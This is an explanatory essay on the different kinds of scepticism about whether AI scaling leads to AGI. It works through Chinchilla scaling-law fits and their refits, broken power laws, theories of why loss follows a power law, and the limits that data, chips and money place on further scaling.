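# Kinds of scepticism about AI scaling, from doubts about power laws to doubts about AGI

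## The claim that scaling leads to AGI, step by step

In artificial intelligence, scaling means building systems with more computing power and data while keeping the basic method much the same. Many people in the field expect scaling to lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do most of the mental work people do. Those who doubt this are called scaling sceptics, but they disagree about what goes wrong. Some expect the measured trends to break, while others think the trends could continue indefinitely without producing general intelligence.

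Two Stanford reports from 2026 appear to reach opposite conclusions. The first takeaway of Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly collection of statistics published in April, is that AI capability "is not plateauing" but accelerating. On 10 November, the panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), which reports every five years, published *AI Goes Mainstream*. Its first takeaway, as listed by Smith (2026) in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, is that scaling powered the main advances of the past five years but is now running into limits of data and computing power. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford's 100-year AI study says scaling is running out of road*, adds the panel's reasons: new high-quality data is scarce, and computing power for the leading models costs too much.

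The AI Index reports results, while the AI100 panel describes a recipe for producing them and what it costs. *Inside the AI Index* (Lynch, 2026) reports, for example, that AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps, went from 20% to 77.3% on a test of real-world tasks in about a year. Results can keep improving as the recipe becomes harder to follow if developers find other methods, and the panel expects them to turn to smarter algorithms, smaller models and more time for models to reason. The panel does not forecast a stall either. Its last takeaway is that, if the present pace holds, the next five years should surprise people as much as the last five did.

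The research and development chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that machine-written text still does not replace real text in pre-training. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter* highlights the Index's passage on "peak data", which includes projections that usable human text could run out between 2026 and 2032.

The headline figures Stanford HAI cites don't fully support the word "accelerating". They include a rise from 60% to nearly 100% in one year on a programming test, which is fast, but showing that progress has sped up would also require the previous year's rate.

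### The terms

**Training.** A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a program compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next and slightly adjusts each parameter to make that token more likely. It repeats this over trillions of tokens. Developers usually then add reinforcement learning, in which the model tries tasks and the program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

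**Compute** is the amount of calculation, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each operation is a single addition or multiplication. As a rule of thumb, pretraining takes six operations per parameter per token: two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. A finished model also uses inference compute whenever it answers, and uses more when it reasons at length or makes many attempts.

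**Loss** measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. The loss on a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. A probability of one half gives 0.69, one in a hundred gives 4.6, and certainty gives zero. The model's loss is the average over many tokens. A loss of 2 corresponds to the uncertainty of choosing among about seven equally likely tokens.

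In a **power law**, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the output by another fixed factor. If ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 0.89, which is close to an early measured value, a loss of 2 falls to 1.78 after the first tenfold increase and to 1.58 after the second. Halving the loss takes six tenfold increases, or a million times the compute. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law, and getting less improvement from each extra dollar does not show that the law has failed.

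**A benchmark** is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. The programming test behind the figure of nearly 100% is SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix 500 real software problems so that automatic tests pass. Benchmarks imperfectly measure ability, meaning what a model can do on tasks people care about. Stanford HAI concede in their chapter on technical performance that benchmarks face growing questions about reliability. For example, in an audit of SWE-bench Verified released in February 2026, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

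**AGI** usually means a system that does most cognitive or economically valuable work at least as well as people do. OpenAI's 2018 charter uses a version of this definition and adds that the system must be highly autonomous. Rival definitions matter a good deal, and a later section covers them.

### Five steps

With these terms in hand, the argument from scaling to AGI goes as follows.

1. Inputs keep growing: developers go on using more compute and more data.
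2. Loss falls as a power law of those inputs.
3. Lower loss brings new abilities.
4. The abilities amount to general intelligence.
5. AGI is a real threshold, and crossing it changes the world.

Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. Whether inputs keep growing can largely be checked against records of sales and spending, which so far show growth. In *AI scaling*, a collection from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You estimate that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Josh You also reports for Epoch AI that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in 2023. So when the AI100 panel call frontier compute too costly, they cannot mean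 that companies have stopped buying it. However, these figures are limited evidence for the argument, because much of this hardware runs models for customers, so total capacity can grow faster than the largest training run.

The claim that loss falls as inputs increase is experimental. Researchers train many models of different sizes, fit a curve to their losses and check whether bigger models follow it. This is the best measured step in the argument, but also the furthest from anything a user would notice.

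The next step is to connect prediction scores with the ability to do useful work. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* attempts to cover every step from inputs to abilities. It first estimates the compute, investment, data and energy needed to continue the scale-up until 2030, then forecasts the abilities that would follow, above all in scientific research. It extrapolates these abilities from benchmarks, so the forecast depends on the benchmarks continuing to measure what matters.

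Whether the abilities amount to general intelligence depends on how broad they are. Lynch reports that leading models match or exceed people on competition mathematics and doctoral-level science questions, yet lag behind at telling the time, learning from video and planning over several steps. Robots succeed in only 12% of real household tasks. A believer in scaling sees these gaps as closing, while a sceptic may take them as a sign that the high scores do not come from a general faculty, since a person who could win a mathematical olympiad could also read a clock.

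The claim about a threshold is as much about economics and politics as about computer science. Constantin quotes the AI100 panel's judgement that "AI is not yet paying its way", with no effect visible in macroeconomic data or companies' returns. The panel was judging present systems, which fall short of AGI on most definitions, so this is weak evidence about what AGI would do. It does show that AI systems can achieve high scores for a while without a matching economic effect.

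The argument works only if every step holds, so its conclusion is less certain than any single step. Someone who gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about a 33% chance. This calculation can mislead in two ways. First, forecasters can sometimes skip a step. If benchmark scores rise steadily with compute, they can extrapolate the scores directly, without using loss. Second, even if a step fails, AGI might still arrive through a new method that owes little to scaling.

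### Where the argument came from

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, reviewed seventy years of AI research and concluded that general methods that exploit growing computing power had beaten methods built on human expertise in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision. He was writing about search and learning in general and made no forecast about language models. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, measured the effect of scale on transformers, the network design behind nearly all current language models. It found that loss fell as a power law of model size, data and compute, with some of the trends holding across more than seven orders of magnitude. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind, corrected the earlier guidance on how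 to divide compute between model size and data. After training more than 400 models, the team concluded that developers should increase parameters and data in equal proportion, which made data as pressing a need as chips. They also showed that a model with 70 billion parameters, given more text, beat one with 280 billion trained with the same compute.

Even specialists did not expect the approach to go as far as it has. According to a notice of his talk in Stanford HAI's *AI100* (2026), Michael Wooldridge, the Oxford professor who chaired the AI100 panel, asks why the field's insiders underestimated it when the previous panel made its predictions in 2021. Past underestimates are a reason for sceptics to be careful, but they are little help in predicting which of the five steps might fail next.

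The whole chain appears in the work of people who forecast from it, not in any of the three founding texts. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and a co-author with Kaplan of the 2020 paper, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that as developers add compute and training tasks, AI systems get predictably better at essentially every cognitive skill anyone can measure. He expects AI to surpass people at nearly everything within a few years if the trend continues, which he grants is not certain. His earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) adds the last step, that such systems might fit fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five to ten. Amodei goes directly from compute to skills, without using loss as an intermediate step, and he writes "powerful AI" instead of AGI, a term he finds imprecise.

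Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more mechanical argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024) by counting orders of magnitude. He estimated that growth in physical compute was adding about half an order of magnitude a year and better algorithms about as much again, with further gains from giving models tools and time to think. In his view, this kind of growth had taken OpenAI's models from the level of a preschooler with GPT-2 to that of a bright secondary-school pupil with GPT-4, released four years later. He argued that a similar jump by 2027 could produce a system able to do the work of an AI researcher, and that many copies of it could then speed up AI research itself. He named a shortage of data as a serious uncertainty. The weaker point is probably the comparison with schoolchildren, because it is the only quantity in the argument that he did not measure, and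 the step from abilities to general intelligence depends entirely on it.

### Going on, and going to the right place

Aschenbrenner's forecast can fail because the growth stops, or because it continues but produces something other than a researcher. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) offer a useful way to distinguish these possibilities in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the American research organisation RAND. They say that language models primarily drafted the text, while human researchers directed, checked and revised it. That is a reason to use the report to divide up the dispute but rely on other sources for facts.

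Their "capability crux" covers scaling, architecture and the limits of current approaches. It includes two questions that people often confuse, which are whether models will keep improving on the current path and whether that path leads to AGI. Someone who thinks that language models lack an essential ingredient of intelligence need not be surprised when the next model beats the last one. A slowdown would not prove that person right either, since the money may have run out. But the two questions are not fully separate, because if models keep improving at every new task that critics set, it becomes harder to say what the missing ingredient was needed for.

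Sarma and colleagues also split the last step of the argument by distinguishing capability from deployment and from the transformation of society. A system could meet the definition of AGI in a laboratory years before firms reorganised around it.

The doubts in the following sections attach to the chain at these points:

| Doubt about | What the doubter holds | Step in dispute |
| --- | --- | --- |
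| the law | Loss will stop following the fitted power law | Loss falls with inputs |
| supply | Data, chips, power or money cannot keep growing at the past rate | Inputs keep growing |
| returns | The law holds, but each further gain costs too much | Inputs keep growing |
| pretraining | Scaling pretraining has run its course, whatever other uses of compute may bring | Inputs keep growing, for this one use |
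| abilities | Falling loss does not reliably bring useful new abilities | Lower loss brings abilities |
| sufficiency | Present methods, however far scaled, will not yield general intelligence | Abilities amount to general intelligence |
| the AGI concept | AGI is not a well-defined or useful target | AGI is a real threshold |
| impact | AGI-level ability would not by itself transform the economy quickly | Crossing it changes the world |

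The AI100 panel's first takeaway belongs in the rows on supply and returns, and someone could accept all of it and still believe that AGI is near. Likewise, each doubt in the other rows denies or qualifies one step, and a person who holds it may accept all the other steps.

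## Doubts that loss will keep following a power law

When people argue about whether "the scaling law" will hold, they usually mean a formula that Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted to the final losses of the models they trained:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

L is the loss per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants, chosen to make the formula match the measured losses as closely as possible. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

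E, the irreducible loss or floor, is the loss of an ideal predictor that knows the true probability of every next token. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. A/N^a is a penalty for limited size, since even a perfectly trained transformer with N parameters falls short of the ideal. B/D^b is a penalty for training on only D tokens. A and B set how large the penalties are, and the exponents a and b set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. Ten times the parameters divides the size penalty by 10^0.34, or about 2.2, and ten times the tokens divides the training penalty by 10^0.28, or about 1.9.

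For Chinchilla, DeepMind's model with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the size penalty is 0.083 and the training penalty is 0.163, so the formula gives a loss of 1.94. Multiplying both the parameters and the tokens by ten takes 100 times the compute and lowers the loss to 1.81. Multiplying both by ten again lowers it to 1.75.

Suppose someone knew only the losses of 1.94 and 1.81 and drew a power law with no floor through them. The loss fell by a factor of 0.937, so on this curve it should fall by the same factor each time.

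| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Formula with floor | Pure power law |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.94 | 1.94 |
| 700 billion | 14 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.81 | 1.81 |
| 7 trillion | 140 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁷ | 1.75 | 1.70 |
| 70 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 5.9 × 10²⁹ | 1.72 | 1.59 |

By the last row, the pure power law predicts a loss well below 1.69, which no predictor could reach if the formula's floor is correct. But between the first two rows the curves are nearly identical. At ten times Chinchilla's compute, midway between those rows on a logarithmic scale, the formula gives 1.865 and the pure power law gives 1.874. This difference of about 0.01 would be the only evidence of a floor across a hundredfold range of compute, and a forecaster who missed it would be wrong by 0.05 after the next hundredfold increase.

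### A floor, a small exponent and a break

A floor does not contradict the law, because E is part of the formula. The raw loss curve flattens as it approaches E, but the penalties keep shrinking as the law predicts. In the example, each hundredfold increase in compute roughly halves the distance to the floor, from 0.25 to 0.12 to 0.06.

A small exponent doesn't contradict the power law either. Kaplan and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), found that loss fell in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.050, which gives the previous section's factor of 0.89 per tenfold increase. Whether such slow progress is worth the money is a separate question.

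A break is a change in the power law's exponent at some scale, which makes forecasts for runs above that scale wrong if they are based on runs below it. Of these claims, only the claim that a break will occur contradicts the power law.

Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, argue that the power law is easy to falsify, and that a "flattening", in which loss stops falling as compute grows, would falsify it. In practice this test is hard to apply, because a floor also flattens the curve, and anyone who sees disappointing losses can raise their estimate of the floor, E, and keep the law. If both exponents halved just after the second row of the table, the next hundredfold increase in compute would bring the loss to 1.78 instead of 1.75. Outsiders do not know the floor precisely enough to notice a difference of 0.03. A developer who had fixed E beforehand,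 from many small runs of the same recipe, would have a better chance. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin also expect the exponent to lie between 0.1 and 0.35. Kaplan's 0.050 is outside that range, but a loss curve with an exponent that small still follows a power law.

Kaplan and colleagues made an early forecast of where the law would end. They saw no deviation from a straight trend, but they pointed out that it must level off eventually because natural language is not fully predictable. They also noticed that their trends conflicted, because the trend for compute would eventually predict a lower loss than the trend for data allowed, given how little data their recipe used. The lines crossed at around 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and a loss of 1.7, and they conjectured that transformers might reach their best possible performance there. The compute at the crossing, about 9 × 10²³ FLOP, is only one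 and a half times what was used to train Chinchilla.

The conflict came from a training recipe that gave larger models little extra data. It does not arise under Hoffmann's recipe, which increases data and parameters together. So the power law can appear to end because of a fault in the recipe. The match between Kaplan's 1.7 and Hoffmann's 1.69 probably means little, since the teams used different text and tokenized it differently.

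### How well anyone knows the floor

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the fit without having the original data. They downloaded the paper's chart as a graphics file and worked out the size, compute and loss of each model from the position and colour of its dot. This gave them 240 usable runs, with losses accurate to about 0.01. Fitting the same formula to them produced different constants:

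L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

The standard error of the new floor is 0.03, so the published 1.69 lies about four standard errors away. Besiroglu and colleagues traced the discrepancy to two mistakes. Hoffmann's team had rounded the exponent b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the training penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. Their fitting program had also stopped too early because it averaged the errors over runs instead of adding them up, as one of the lead authors confirmed. The early stop also explains the team's implausibly narrow confidence intervals, which would have required about 600,000 training runs.

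With the new constants, the losses in the first three rows of the worked example become 1.97, 1.89 and 1.85. Chinchilla's loss is then 0.16 above the floor instead of 0.25, so the maximum further improvement from this recipe shrinks by more than a third. The original formula gives a loss of 1.81 for the second row, which is slightly below the new floor.

None of this is evidence against the power law. The refitted formula matches the runs closely, apart from five outliers in which large models were trained on very few tokens. It also agrees with the 20 tokens per parameter that DeepMind used for Chinchilla, whereas the published constants imply about 70. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) tested how much various perturbations would change the original results and found the advice on dividing compute robust. That advice can hold even if the floor, E, is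 wrong, because the best balance between parameters and tokens depends only on the two penalties.

Forecasts of the loss itself are more fragile. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) looked for other sets of constants that match the same runs at least as well as those found by the standard method, which starts from a grid of guesses, improves each guess step by step and keeps the best. They used four real series of runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data and Meta's runs for Llama 3. When they extrapolated to 300 times the largest run's compute, equally good fits gave estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of between 14 and 146.

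Some of that disagreement comes from poor fitting. With a grid close to the usual one, the standard method's error was 2% to 180% above the lowest possible. But better fitting does not always remove the disagreement. On an artificial dataset, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits, both within 1% of the best possible, that disagreed by a factor of 75.

These factors look less alarming when expressed as loss, because near the floor a small difference in loss corresponds to a huge difference in compute. On Hoffmann's formula, a hundredfold increase in compute from Chinchilla's scale lowers the loss by only 0.12. The ranges include every near-best fit regardless of how probable each one is, so they are not confidence intervals. But they are calculated on the assumption that the formula has the right shape, and allowing for a possible break would widen them.

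Several groups also doubt the shape of the curve. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that Hoffmann's formula describes the original runs well when fitted to all of them. When the formula was fitted only to the smaller runs and used to predict the larger ones, its predictions got worse as the gap in compute grew.

*Skaling* (2026) proposes a rival formula that combines Hoffmann's exponents with Kaplan's way of linking model size and data. On the Farseer set of runs, Hoffmann's formula accounted for 99.5% of the variation in loss, and the rival for 99.8%. When fitted to the full set, the two had similar errors on the most distant predictions, 2.5 for Hoffmann's and 2.3 for the rival on the paper's scale. When fitted to an L-shaped subset, they had errors of 9.8 and 1.6. A near-perfect fit to past runs is therefore weak evidence for a forecast,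 whether an optimist or a sceptic makes it. Better-fitting rivals of this kind change the details of the curve, but they give no reason to think that loss will stop falling.

### Broken power laws

Hoffmann and colleagues found a hint in their own results that the trend bends. They fitted straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of their most efficient runs and got different projections. They described this as slight curvature and left it for later work.

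Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that allows for such bends. With one break, and with letters matched to those above, it is:

y = E + k·x^(−c) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f)

Here y is the loss or another measure of error, x is the input that grows, and k sets the height of the curve. When x is far below d, the bracket is close to 1 and the curve is an ordinary power law with exponent c. When x is far above d, the bracket contributes a factor of (x/d)^(−g), so the exponent becomes c + g. The break is at d, and f determines how gradual it is. After the break, progress speeds up if g is positive and slows or even reverses if g is negative. Each further break adds another bracket with three more constants.

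With enough breaks, this formula could fit almost any smooth curve, so a good fit doesn't show that it is right. Caballero and colleagues instead fitted it and rival formulas to the smaller runs and compared how well each predicted the largest ones. Their formula predicted best on 69% of the image-classification tasks, against 14% for the next best formula, and on 75% of the language tasks, against 10%.

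Those totals mix very different measures, many of them error rates on particular tasks. For the test loss of language models, the results favour the ordinary law. In the five such cases, all with training data as the input, adding a floor to a pure power law cut the prediction error by a factor of 10 to 22. Adding breaks as well reduced the error by a further 14% to 41% in four cases and increased it in the fifth. The remaining errors were around a tenth of a percent. The models had up to about a billion parameters, so these results cannot rule out a break at the frontier.

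A separate experiment shows why nobody can rule out a sharp break in the trend. Caballero and colleagues trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, and the error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only after including runs with at least 720 examples. When they simulated the curve without noise, as if they had unlimited repeats, they still needed runs with at least 415. They conclude that no existing method can predict what follows a sharp break if it lies far enough beyond the largest run. A sceptic can fairly say that a long straight line does not guarantee that the trend will continue. But the same argument gives no reason to expect a break at any particular scale, or to expect a change for the worse, since the break in the addition experiment was an improvement.

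*Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) argues that a single best-fitting curve, with or without breaks, does not show how uncertain the extrapolation is.

The word "broken" can also mislead. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) uses "broken power law" to mean a floor plus two power-law terms in compute. As compute grows, the term with the smaller exponent becomes the larger of the two, and progress gradually slows. Hoffmann's formula has the same form when parameters and tokens grow together, with exponents of 0.17 and 0.14 in compute. The standard scaling law is therefore already "broken" in this sense, and finding another such bend would not show that scaling had failed.

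### Why loss follows a power law at all

If researchers can't explain why loss follows a power law, the trend could stop at any point. A theory of where the power law comes from might make it possible to predict where it ends.

Hoffmann and colleagues cite results from classical statistics for simpler settings, where each penalty shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of its input, so both exponents would be 0.5. The measured exponents are well below that, and something about language or transformers must explain the difference.

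*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for training data from two measurable properties of text. One is how quickly the statistical link between two tokens weakens with distance. In TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT models, the link between tokens n places apart weakens as n^(−0.88). A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the link at that distance is stronger than chance coincidences in the training data, which have a strength of around P^(−0.5) when there are P training tokens. The longest usable distance is where the two strengths are equal, so it grows as P^(1/1.76). With ten times the data, a model can therefore use tokens about 3.7 times as far back.

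The other property is how much longer context reduces uncertainty about the next token. In TinyStories, the part of that uncertainty that more context could remove falls as n^(−0.325). Combined with the growth in usable distance, this means the loss above the floor should fall as P^(−0.325/1.76), or about P^(−0.185). The same calculation for WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles, gives P^(−0.141). The team trained transformers from scratch on both collections and, without fitting any constant to the loss curves, found them consistent with these predictions over most of the range they tested. This is stronger evidence than a good fit, because the predictions could easily have been wrong.

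According to this theory, the power law ends when loss approaches the floor set by the uncertainty that remains even with unlimited context, or earlier if the usable distance reaches the longest passage the model can take in. In the second case, a longer context window would restart progress.

Cagnetta and colleagues tested distances of only a few tens of tokens, whereas leading models have context windows of 100,000 tokens or more and train on trillions of tokens. They leave open whether the theory holds at that scale. In WikiText the links between tokens weaken in two stages, and the calculation uses only the first, up to a distance of about 32. If the theory is right, the exponent should change once models learn mainly from longer distances, which would be a real break in the power law, caused by the text itself. Their derived exponents are also about half the data exponents that Hoffmann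 and Besiroglu fitted. The choice of text could explain the gap, but nobody can tell until someone applies the calculation to the kind of web text that developers use.

Cagnetta and colleagues also survey rival explanations of the power law, which have different implications for how it would end. Michaud and colleagues (2023) suppose that knowledge comes in separate pieces whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, so a few are very common and many are rare. Models learn the common pieces first, so each further gain is smaller. If so, the power law should hold until models run out of rarer pieces to learn, which would happen sooner if the training set lacked them.

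Liu and colleagues (2025) get a power law from the way models store more features in a layer than it has dimensions. The power law appears even when the features themselves don't follow one. If this packing is the main cause, gains from larger models should run out once there is room to store every feature separately. Barkeshli and colleagues (2026) also found power laws in models trained on data that had none, in their case random walks over networks. These results suggest that the law depends less on peculiarities of human text. They also weaken every claim to have found the cause, since several mechanisms produce the same curve.

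In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) combines the penalties differently. In his theory only the larger penalty counts, so whichever is scarcer, data or model size, sets the loss. If Chinchilla were made ten times larger but still trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, its loss would fall from 1.94 to 1.89 under Hoffmann's formula. Under Majumdar's theory, it would not fall at all if data was already the scarcer input. If he is right, a shortage of data would stop progress more abruptly than Hoffmann's formula suggests. However, the theory assumes a power law in how tasks are structured, so it explains the power law in loss only as far as that assumption is true.

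Majumdar also makes the floor depend on the information a model receives. Uncertainty about a customer's preferences is irreducible for a model that has never seen them, but it shrinks when someone adds them to the prompt. Cagnetta's floor similarly falls as the context lengthens. Reaching the floor would therefore mean that a model had extracted everything it could from a certain kind of input, but it would be little evidence of what the model could do with more information.

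The law also depends on how developers choose their data. Cagnetta and colleagues cite Sorscher and colleagues (2022), who made error fall faster than a power law by carefully selecting training examples. Cagnetta and colleagues also raise the possibility that some undiscovered design could have a larger exponent, so that its loss would fall faster with more data. The known theories explain how particular methods behave on particular text, and none shows that the present exponents are a limit on learning in general.

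### Predictions made before the result

The best test of the law is to predict a large run's loss before it finishes. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes such a test. OpenAI trained smaller models with the same method, using at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and fitted a power law with a floor to their losses. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI used this fit to predict the model's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. It reported that the prediction was highly accurate. Rushing and Gomez-Lavin cite the report's chart as evidence that the trend continued with more compute.

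Two later reports describe similar predictions. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek LLM* (2024) that small experiments had accurately predicted the loss of models trained with up to 1,000 times the compute. Meta reported in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) that it had used training runs with thousands of times less compute to predict its largest model's loss on the correct answers to a science test, and had then used that loss to predict the model's score. The predicted score was slightly too low.

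These are long extrapolations, and a serious break in the power law within their range should have made them inaccurate. But they may make forecasting look more reliable than it is, because a company has little reason to publish a forecast that failed. Their accuracy is also hard to reconcile with the finding that equally good fits can disagree widely at 300 times the compute. The discrepancy may arise partly because developers control the whole training recipe and can run many more small models than outsiders see, and partly because a prediction can be close in loss but far off in compute.

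No public evidence shows loss departing from its power law at the frontier, but this is limited support for the law because the leading developers publish almost no loss data. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training data and compute, and its chart of the loss prediction showed compute only relative to GPT-4's, so outsiders could not check the prediction. Reports on newer flagship models generally give benchmark scores and safety tests but no pretraining loss curves. Researchers testing the law in 2026 still relied on DeepMind's 2022 training runs, partly using values that Besiroglu and colleagues had read from the colours of dots on a chart.

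Even if every company published its final losses, comparing them would not show whether loss still follows a power law. Companies divide text into tokens differently and measure loss on different text, and each new generation of models changes the data and design as well as the scale. The power law describes how loss falls when a developer scales up a single training recipe, and outsiders cannot see enough runs of any current recipe to tell whether its losses still follow the curve.

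## Doubts that more data, chips and money can be had, or are worth it

Someone can accept the power law and still doubt that developers will scale models much further. Whether developers can obtain ten times the data or compute depends on the web and the power grid, and whether the lower loss would repay the cost depends on the market for AI services.

### Running out of text

The most precise forecast of a shortage is about text. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated when the largest training sets would grow as large as the stock of public text written by people.

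To estimate the stock of text, they started from Google's index, which they put at about 250 billion pages. An average page holds about 7,000 bytes of plain text, and a token takes up about four bytes. Allowing for the uncertainty in each number, they estimated 510 trillion tokens, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. They then kept only 10% to 40% of this text, because much of the web is too low in quality to help a model. They also assumed that training on the same text more than once could multiply the useful stock by up to five. These adjustments gave an effective stock of 300 to 400 trillion tokens.

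The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and had been growing about 2.4-fold a year. To project demand, Villalobos and colleagues gave equal weight to this trend and to an estimate based on growth in compute. Under Hoffmann's recipe, data should grow as the square root of compute, so five times the compute needs 2.2 times the text. In the median projection, demand reaches the stock of text in 2028, when a training run would use about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The full range is 2026 to 2032. If developers train smaller models on more text so that they are cheaper to run, as many do, the shortage comes about a year earlier.

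Epoch AI earlier expected developers to exhaust high-quality text in about 2024. It moved the date back after researchers found that carefully filtered web pages could train better models than hand-picked collections, which made much more text usable. The 2026 to 2032 range has lasted longer, and Stanford's 2026 AI Index still cites it. The few figures that developers disclose fit the projected growth. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Alibaba reported 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025, which is 2.4 times as many. At that rate, a training run would need 300 trillion tokens by late 2027 and 400 trillion by early 2028. Two companies are weak evidence for a trend, though, and the leading American developers no longer publish their token counts.

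Finding more human text would delay a shortage only briefly, because demand grows exponentially. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that private posts and messages could raise the raw total to about 3 quadrillion tokens, but even if privacy law allowed their use, this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. Paying people to write is a worse option, since ten million people typing all day would produce about 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars.

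Running out of text would also matter less for the loss than the word "exhaustion" suggests. Hoffmann's formula adds 0.16 to Chinchilla's loss for limited data. For a model trained on 400 trillion tokens it would add 0.03, or 0.01 with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted. A developer who had used up the web would therefore gain very little from more text of the same kind. This somewhat eases the worry about supply, but it supports those who doubt the returns, since they can ask why anyone would pay to lower the loss by the last few hundredths.

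### Making the same text go further

In *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) trained about 400 models to test how much repeated text helps. Up to four passes over the same text were almost as good as new text, but each further pass helped less. By their fitted formula, four passes help as much as fresh text about 3.7 times the length of the original, and unlimited passes help only as much as fresh text about 16 times its length. The forecast of 2028 already counts repeated text as part of the stock, so this result does not move the date later.

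In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Konwoo Kim and colleagues (2025) asked how well a developer could do with fixed data and unlimited compute. Making models bigger and repeating the text eventually made the loss worse, because the models memorised the text. The team fixed this by using 30 times the usual weight decay, a setting that discourages memorising by pulling parameters towards zero. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions. With both changes, they could match the standard recipe using about a fifth of the data. A single model one-eighth the size of the averaged group could then learn to imitate it and keep 83% of the benefit from averaging.

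Their experiments used 200 million tokens, less than a millionth of the usable web, so the claim that the gain persists at larger scales is an extrapolation. If it holds, a fivefold saving in data would cover nearly two years of growth in demand. It would also replace a shortage of data with a greater need for chips.

Better filtering saves compute by throwing text away, so it improves the returns but makes the supply problem worse. In *DataComp-LM* (2024), Jeffrey Li and colleagues scored web pages with a simple classifier, kept the best tenth and trained a model with 7 billion parameters on them. It performed about as well as Meta's Llama 3 8B on a range of tests, with 6.6 times less compute. That is far more than the modest gains Villalobos and colleagues expected from choosing data well.

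Text written by models is the most plentiful substitute for human text. According to a report that Villalobos and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models were producing 100 billion words a day, or about 36 trillion a year. Models trained repeatedly on their own output can lose the variety of human writing, and in 2024 the evidence on whether such text helps was mixed. For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025), Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained over 1,000 models to test this more systematically. When the training set was large, models trained on one-third rephrased web pages and two-thirds ordinary ones reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on ordinary pages alone. Training only on rephrased pages was no faster, and training only on machine-written textbooks gave a higher loss. These results suggest that synthetic text can stretch the supply of human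 text but needs to be mixed with it.

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* explains that mathematics and programming are less exposed to a shortage of data because their answers are easier to check than to find. A developer can have a model write a huge number of problems and solutions, check them automatically and train only on those that pass. No such check exists for a legal strategy or a novel, so a shortage of data could slow progress in some subjects while it stays fast in others.

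Villalobos and colleagues think developers will probably get round the data shortage, so they are not sceptics themselves. They quote Dario Amodei's 2023 estimate of a 10% chance that lack of data would halt scaling.

### Chips, electricity and money

The compute used to train leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010, according to Epoch AI estimates collected by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. The world's total stock of AI computing power has grown more slowly, about 3.3-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year and the total stock kept growing at its current rate, the largest training run's share of the stock would rise by about half each year. Starting from 1%, it would need nearly all of the world's AI computing power after eleven years.

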